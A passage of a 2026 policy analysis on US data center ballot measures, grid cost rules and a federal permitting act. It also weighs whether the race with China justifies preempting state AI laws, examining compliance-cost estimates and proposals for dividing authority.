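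FERC kept defending the states' role even after *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president firmer control over the agency. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that don't bring matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM then proposed to study new data centers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The other grid operators filed their own plans, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) found no single national approach emerging, so the electricity rules for data centers still vary by region.

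### Counting the ballot measures

Data centers lost nearly every local vote about them on November 3, 2026, but news outlets and law firms have described the results slightly differently. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) cites a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia, in which data centers lost 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. Nine of these 40 measures were advisory, so 31 had legal force.

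The 27 approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three moratoriums of six months each. Many of the partial bans apply to data centers of 25 megawatts or more. A town with that limit could still accept a conventional data center, but not the imaginary Ohio site, which is 40 times the limit.

Lundry, who built a rival tracker for Redbud Consulting, counted 47 measures on the same day and 46 wins for the restricting side. Most of the difference seems to be in Maine, where he lists seven moratoriums or pauses and Bonatesta lists three moratoriums. Maine doesn't report local results centrally (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026), so the counts depend on what each town publishes. Ballotpedia also reports a total of 47 in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), but that total adds six votes from earlier in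 the year to Ballotpedia's 41.

The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. According to Trish, in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, a data center was already under way there, and local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cost the town revenue. The ballot question also didn't mention data centers, which may have helped defeat the rule.

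The median share for the restricting side was about 77 percent. But these 47 votes drew only about 260,000 ballots in total, and they took place where somebody cared enough to put the question to voters, often because of a nearby project. National surveys are better evidence of national opinion, and they also show majorities opposed. In an August survey of 1,000 adults published by Talking Points Memo, 65 percent opposed a data center in their community, as did 52 percent of Republicans.

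### What voters were objecting to

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't distinguish voters worried about AI from those worried about their electricity bills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Trish urges caution with exit polls because of their methods.

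Lundry argues that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see. The August survey only partly supports him. When researchers asked opponents why, in their own words, they opposed data centers, 28 percent raised the environment, 15 percent quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 percent utility costs. The last figure probably understates concern about bills, because people who worry about them may well mention something else first. Still, lower bills alone seem unlikely to win over most opponents.

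The worry about electricity bills has a basis. The price of a kilowatt-hour rose by more than 6 percent in the past year and 39 percent in five years, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Data centers are only one cause, and their share varies by region. It is large in PJM's territory, where PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Broadband Breakfast reported that PJM's independent monitor attributed $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four annual auctions to data centers.

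A data center can raise other people's bills even if it pays for all its own power. Suppose a region's customers need 10 gigawatts and pay power plants $100 million a year per gigawatt, or $1 billion in total. A new one-gigawatt data center pushes the price up to $120 million per gigawatt. The data center pays $120 million a year for its own power, but the other customers now pay $1.2 billion for the same 10 gigawatts.

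Some towns are more concerned about water. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that voters in one part of Kansas banned, for ten years, data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 500,000 gallons a day, 20 megawatts or 50 acres. A one-gigawatt site that cools its chips by evaporating water would almost certainly exceed both water limits. Designs that recirculate water use much less, though they can need more electricity.

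### The Affordability and Jobs Act

Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate voted 73–25 to advance it on November 9, less than a week after the election, and passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, according to WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Trump signed it on December 3 (The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026)).

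One part of the act speeds up construction. It sets a two-year target for major federal environmental reviews, which now take more than four years on average, and gives opponents 150 days to challenge many permits in court (EC&M's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Accelerate Energy Infrastructure Development*). It also limits agencies' power to revoke permits, which will make it harder for a later president to undo this one's approvals. FERC gains authority to approve certain interstate transmission lines (TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*).

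For the site in Ohio, the forest review should go faster, and FERC might be able to approve the power line if the state refused. The town could still reject the data center, because Congress gave the federal government some authority over power lines but left data center zoning to local governments.

The other part concerns who pays. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes it from the September text, which the sponsors later moved to amend, so details may have changed. If a data center needs 20 megawatts or more, its utility can't pass on to other customers any cost that exists only because the data center connected. States can charge the data center more than those costs and use the surplus to cut other customers' rates. They can also make it supply its own generation, or put it behind factories in the queue for power. It is unusual for a law that a president promoted by warning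 about China to give states more explicit power over data centers, as these last provisions do.

The protection covers only data centers that connect after the act became law, so it won't reverse increases that customers already pay. FERC must also write a rule on transmission prices, which could take about two and a half years, until mid-2029, according to Legal 500's account of the deadlines. It is also unclear whether the extra $200 million in the auction example counts as a cost of the new data center. The definition seems broad enough to include it, but when dozens of sites connect at once, a utility will struggle to determine which one raised the price.

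Most Democrats voted against the act. Senator Maria Cantwell objected that it weakened protection for clean water and tribal sovereignty. Oregon's Jeff Merkley warned of "a flood of natural gas for data centers" while Trump obstructed transmission for renewable power. Among supporters who share their climate goals, Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, argued that gas already had easier permits and that renewables would stay at a disadvantage without the act, according to Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026). Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists called the bill "agnostic about what gets built". Its effect on emissions will therefore depend heavily on which projects federal officials choose to help.

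Supporters in Congress sold the act mostly on its domestic benefits, not on competition with China. Senate Majority Leader John Thune promised households savings of hundreds of dollars a year, and the Democrats who voted with Republicans stressed union jobs and making data centers pay. Trump's warning about China may have moved some Republicans, but the act needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and lower household bills were a better argument for winning them.

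### Whether overriding towns would speed construction

Congress could go further and limit local zoning, as it did for cell towers in 1996. Under that law, towns keep their zoning power over towers but can't use it to shut out mobile service entirely. A similar law for data centers would fit the argument that the country is in an AI race better than most preemption of state AI laws does, because a zoning board can stop a data center from being built.

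The main reply is that data centers cannot be built quickly without local consent. Soon after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, the Atlantic Council's *To avoid an AI data-center bubble, Washington must change how it works* argued that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in two years. It called for Washington to coordinate more closely with the states. Sommers made a similar point while arguing for speed. He said that if energy supply falls behind, consumers will "revolt" and the country will end up with fewer data centers.

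If Congress overrode a town, residents could still sue or press state regulators to refuse favorable electricity terms, which the new act makes easier. If the regulators refused, Congress would have to override them too. Its members would also have to take an unpopular side. In a Pew survey cited by FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 58 percent of adults disliked politicians who supported building data centers near their homes or communities.

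Local bans seem to have had little effect on the country's computing power so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. The delayed projects are about 6 percent of that. This share is hard to compare with the Atlantic Council's $64 billion, which covers opposition of every kind, but other bottlenecks look tighter. Wright said in December that over a trillion dollars of approved and funded projects were waiting on permits, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. An executive at Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, said the company couldn't hire transmission planners fast enough, a shortage that overriding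 zoning boards would not fix.

The cost could grow, because the new bans mostly affect projects that don't have permits yet. Ohio alone has more than 200 data centers planned or under construction, and those with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Later projects are less certain to be built.

For now, paying for consent looks like the better approach. Harwood's voters accepted the argument about revenue, and the act gives states a way to show households that data centers lower their rates. Payment won't persuade people who object to the noise or to AI itself, but a company needs only some towns to agree. However, Conserve Ohio, a coalition that helped draft many of the local measures, is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to prohibit large data centers statewide. If the amendment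 passed and other big states copied it, companies could no longer just try the next town, and Congress would have a much stronger reason to intervene.

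## Does the fear of losing the lead justify moving authority?

When a town refuses a data center, people can measure the lost capacity in gigawatts. It is harder to measure how much a state AI law slows a developer. Anyone who wants to move authority over AI because of China still has to show that the present arrangement slows the country enough to matter (the third premise of the race argument) and that another one would be faster without unacceptable drawbacks (the fourth). Supporters have mostly defended the third premise with estimates of compliance costs and the fourth with general arguments for national rules.

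### The case for one national authority

A state's AI rules often affect people outside the state. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reason, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." He says, for example, that the California privacy regulator's rule on automated decisions makes companies re-engineer products they sell nationwide. People in Ohio then live with California's choice but can't vote against the officials who made it.

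This objection is strongest for rules on training, which a developer can't follow in just one state. Even Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development. He also accepts that early laws can be hard to undo once an industry has adapted to them, which is a reason to preempt bad ones before they spread.

Access to classified intelligence is another reason for federal authority. If American intelligence agencies learn that a foreign government has stolen a model, federal officials can act on the information, while a California regulator may never see it. So only the federal government can do certain jobs. But a state doesn't need classified information to make developers publish safety plans, and federal agencies can share some intelligence with state officials who hold clearances.

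The country also needs one negotiator abroad. If the United States and China agreed to limit some dangerous kind of model, the federal government would have to carry out the agreement in all fifty states. The Constitution already covers most of this, because it forbids states to make treaties and puts treaties above state law. Congress could wait for an agreement before overriding state laws. A state law stricter than the agreement would rarely stop the country from complying with it.

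Small firms may have the most to gain from a single set of rules. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argue that a company operating nationwide effectively has to follow the strictest state's rules. They report that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. Owners may exaggerate in a survey how much they would cut back, but the worry is reasonable.

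### How many state laws bind frontier developers

Advocates of preemption often begin with the number of state bills. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the trade group CCIA, counts 1,134 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent. Its data end in July, before California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The New York and Illinois laws came later still, so the 131 probably include no law written specifically for frontier developers.

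Three such laws now exist, and they overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as having the same scope, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's.

The patchwork is much bigger for companies that use AI to screen job applicants or set prices, and it is still growing. Broadband Breakfast reported that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 after CCIA had asked him to veto it. But the number of those laws is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build a frontier model.

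### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which he calculates in three steps:

1. He takes a forecast that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035, which is about $660 billion in that year.
2. He spreads the growth evenly over the decade, for a total of about $3.2 trillion in extra output.
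3. He assumes that the government collects 17.3 percent of it, the historical average.

The forecast comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon compared an economy that has AI with one that doesn't, and his model contains no state laws. In his table, Wagener relabeled the economy with AI as the economy "with federal preemption" and presented the difference from the official baseline as the benefit of preemption.

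This credits preemption with all the growth that AI brings. That would be correct only if state laws would otherwise prevent all of that growth for ten years, and Wagener himself says only that adoption would probably slow significantly. Arnon, whose forecasts CCIA relies on, also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could cut deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, which is less than overriding state AI laws would raise on CCIA's figures.

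The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener assumes that preemption would increase AI use in professional services by 20 percent and that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive. He multiplies the two to get 3 percent and applies that to $1.3 trillion of contracts. He offers no evidence for the 20 percent. The multiplication also works only if an additional 20 percent of all workers start using AI. If half of workers already used it and preemption increased the number of users by 20 percent, the share using AI would rise from 50 to 60 percent, and the saving would be half as large.

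We can apply the same guess to the tax revenue. If preemption raised AI use by a fifth, and the growth from AI rose in proportion, preemption would account for one sixth of the total, or about $94 billion over ten years. This estimate isn't reliable either, but at least it doesn't assume that state laws would stop AI completely.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. His estimate of contract savings then fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because he assumed a smaller productivity gain. His estimate of tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, despite a lower growth forecast, because he changed how he counted the extra output. In May he had counted the same $120 billion every year, but in November he let the gains accumulate, reaching about $660 billion in 2035.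 None of these changes came from new evidence about the effects of state laws.

In his defense, he used the lowest of four forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects a gain nearly seven times as large, and if that forecast is right, even a small delay in adopting AI would be expensive. But we would still need to know how much delay state laws cause. The tax assumption is doubtful too, because AI may shift income from wages to profits, which the government taxes differently. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale analysis in which a slow AI boost hardly changes federal revenue in 2030. In its rapid-growth scenario, where workers receive a falling share of income, revenue rises by $216 billion that year.

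### What compliance costs a large developer and a small firm

Estimates for particular rules are more useful. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, collects several. Economists working for California estimated that a business would spend 120 hours on a new risk assessment in the first year, at a cost of $6,768. Complying with rules on automated decisions would take up to 360 hours of programming, or $32,810. Later years would cost 15 to 30 percent as much. Rinehart prefers to assume that every business under the state's privacy law must comply, which puts the ten-year cost of the two rules at $39 billion to $61 billion.

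For frontier developers, the closest figure he gives is for a federal rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required companies with very advanced models or computing clusters to report to the department every quarter. Officials estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called that estimate much too low, and a technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 a year for each company.

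Suppose the executive was right, all fifty states adopt the same rule, and a developer can't reuse any of its work from one state in another. The developer would pay about $41 million a year, or $122 million over three years. That is 1.2 percent of the $10 billion in three-year AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act's top tier begins.

A small firm that spends $1 million a year in total, uses AI to screen job applicants in California and has never trained a frontier model would have no costs under the frontier laws. But Crenshaw and Richards say California's new privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules will cost small businesses there nearly $16,000 a year.

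| | Large frontier developer | Small firm that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending over three years | $10 billion on AI | $3 million in total (illustrative) |
| Rule | Quarterly reports on models | California's privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules |
| Three-year cost in one state | $2.4 million, or 0.02% | $48,000, or 1.6% |
| Three-year cost if more states copy the rule and no work carries over | $122 million in 50 states, or 1.2% | $240,000 in 5 states, or 8% |

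The developer would actually pay more, because Illinois will also require audits. The small firm might pay less, since some of the $16,000 covers the cost of complying with rules unrelated to AI, and work done for one state would usually help in the next. California's economists also counted only 52,326 businesses subject to its privacy law, so many small firms wouldn't have to comply.

Even allowing for considerable error, state AI laws are a much heavier burden on small users of AI than on the companies that the American lead mostly depends on. Congress or a state could help small firms by exempting them or by accepting another state's paperwork, without changing who regulates frontier models.

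Compliance costs are also a poor measure of delay, which is what the race argument is about. A developer with $10 billion can pay lawyers but can't recover a lost month. According to Mayer Brown's summary, SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before they offer a new frontier model to others. The summary lists no duty to wait for the state's approval. A law that required approval could slow the country far more, even if it cost less to comply with.

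Some cost estimates for broader rules are much higher. Crenshaw and Richards calculate that a national version of Colorado's original AI law could reduce employment by up to 713,000 jobs and GDP by $53.7 billion by 2030. That result depends on another group's projection that the law would lower productivity by 1 percent. Nobody could check the projection because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate, made three years before the European Union adopted its AI Act, that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. Still, that estimate is a reason to expect detailed rules on many uses of AI to cost far more than requiring a few reports about frontier models.

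All these figures are rough. Rinehart describes a federal audit of 200 paperwork estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. He argues that official estimates tend to be too low, and he asked three chatbots to estimate the hours for the reporting rule. They gave 280, 380 and 1,140, compared with the official 333. The chatbots' estimates are weak evidence, but even 1,140 hours wouldn't make quarterly reports a serious obstacle for a company spending billions of dollars.

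### The case for divided authority

Supporters of state authority can admit that fifty sets of rules waste some money. They argue that nobody knows yet which AI rules are worth having, and that several legislatures will find out sooner than one would.

Bullock compares AI with electricity. Early direct current traveled only a few miles, so cities regulated it. States began to take over in 1907, as alternating current let power travel farther. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on sales across state lines, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale power and left retail sales to the states. Nobody in the 1880s could have designed this division, because it depended on technology that hadn't spread yet.

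If states are free to pass laws, Congress also learns from the bad ones. Bullock points out that Colorado's first AI law built support for preemption before it took effect. Under a broad moratorium, neither Congress nor the courts would see which state rules help and which get in the way.

The comparison is weaker on speed, because electricity took about fifty years to reach its settlement and a country with a lead of several months can't wait that long to correct a serious mistake. Bullock suggests preempting narrow kinds of state law for perhaps two years at a time. That would limit the damage from either a bad state law or a bad decision to preempt one, though companies would have to plan for the possibility that the state rules would return.

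States and cities can also respond faster to some harms. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports that critics of the 2025 moratorium argued local officials are often the first to hear complaints and notice a pattern. If a welfare office's software wrongly cuts off payments, the people affected will probably call the county long before anyone in Washington hears about it. But county officials have no such advantage in noticing that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon.

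Dividing authority also limits regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A single state may be easier to capture than a federal agency, because its legislators have fewer staff and less technical help. But a company that wins over one state still faces the laws of the others. Under a federal ceiling, a company that captures the agency in charge weakens protection everywhere.

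Displacing the states also means losing their investigators. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which Hung discusses, Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal program, so it would have to pay for new federal enforcement or persuade states to volunteer. The FRONTIER Act tries to persuade them by letting state attorneys general sue under its rules. Without either, a national standard could apply in every state but rarely be enforced.

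### Does loosening rules make a country safer?

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, challenges the security argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He says this belief depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development substantially, and that winning the race makes a country safer despite the extra risks.

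He disputes the first by citing a chatbot ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. He concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. Most estimates still put the American lead at several months in late 2026, but he was right that it would be short.

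Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is weaker. A British program that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to get authorization by 40 percent, and the median American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases compare one way of regulating with another. They are good reasons to give regulators deadlines and enough staff, but they don't show whether a regulated industry is faster than an unregulated one. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do harm, and cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

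The third assumption matters most to him. Rivals soon copy what the leader builds, so a country that rushes out a dangerous capability also helps its rivals get it sooner. He expects this to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation first, then biological threats, and eventually the danger of AI systems that nobody can control. Each government loosens its rules because the others might, which makes them all less safe.

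But an American safety law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that is good at hacking. If such a model is coming anyway, a lead at least gives Americans time to prepare for it. A short lead could also matter more than Abiri expects. He grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority were decisive, and it could be decisive if each generation of AI greatly speeds up work on the next.

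The fear of losing the lead is a good argument against rules that cause real delays. It is much weaker against rules that barely delay anyone, such as incident reporting, and some safety rules protect the lead. Developing a model quickly doesn't help a country stay ahead if a foreign spy then steals the weights, and the FRONTIER Act's safety plans would have to cover security for model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

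Abiri's argument is about how strict the rules should be, not who writes them. A strict federal law could satisfy him as well as fifty strict state laws, so his argument counts against moving authority mainly when the move is meant to weaken the rules.

### What China's experience can tell us

Although China's developers have gained ground under binding national rules, Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they finished a security assessment. That is longer than the average lead Epoch AI measured for early 2026, so a similar delay for every American model could matter a great deal.

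But approvals soon became faster. Within three weeks of the rules taking effect, eleven companies reportedly had permission to offer their services to the public, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Officials had also softened the draft rules by dropping a plan to license every service in advance and an accuracy requirement that companies could hardly have met.

Both sides can use this history, since Chinese officials kept their checks but eased the rules, apparently because they worried about slowing companies. We can't tell how much it helped that the rules were national, so this history isn't evidence for American preemption. The United States built its lead without a general national AI law, though few state laws bound its developers at the time.

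### Ways to divide the work

Most serious proposals divide AI policy between the federal government and the states, but they differ on which parts each should control. One is a draft statute by Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It would create national transparency rules for frontier developers in exchange for displacing state laws on several other subjects.

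| Proposal | State rules it would displace | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Rules on developing AI models | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | New duties on disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting | No limit |
| Ball's draft | Rules on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and "mental health" | 3 years |
| Bullock's approach | Narrow categories in which Congress has chosen a policy | Perhaps 2 years |

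The Great American AI Act draft would probably displace a state law that made companies train their chatbots not to encourage teenagers to harm themselves, because training is part of development, even though the harm happens when someone uses the product. Watermarks, which label a picture as AI-generated, raise the same problem. A developer has to build the watermark in, but it protects the people who later see the picture. ArcaMax reports that the draft would have displaced part of a California law on watermarking.

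The FRONTIER Act would most likely leave the chatbot law alone, because it preserves state laws that protect minors. Ball's draft might block it. Bullock thinks the draft's mental health category is far too broad and would block harmless or useful state laws, though he praises Ball for saying exactly which subjects states would lose authority over. Ball's federal rules also mostly concern different problems from the state laws he would displace, so a frontier developer's safety report, for example, wouldn't protect a tenant from an unfair pricing algorithm.

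Dividing authority by type of risk makes the most sense. The federal government's intelligence, testing center and reach across state lines are most useful against catastrophes. States are better placed to deal with unfair hiring software or a harmful chatbot, because they hear from the people affected and already enforce consumer law. The line between these risks won't always be clear. If a model helps criminals shut down one hospital and three patients die, the harm is far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so states should be able to act on it.

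Congress should also follow Bullock's rule and displace state law only where it has decided on a policy of its own, even if that policy is to leave something unregulated. A closer race with China would be a good reason to make the federal part of this arrangement faster and better staffed, but it would add very little to the case for taking hiring, pricing and chatbot laws away from the states.
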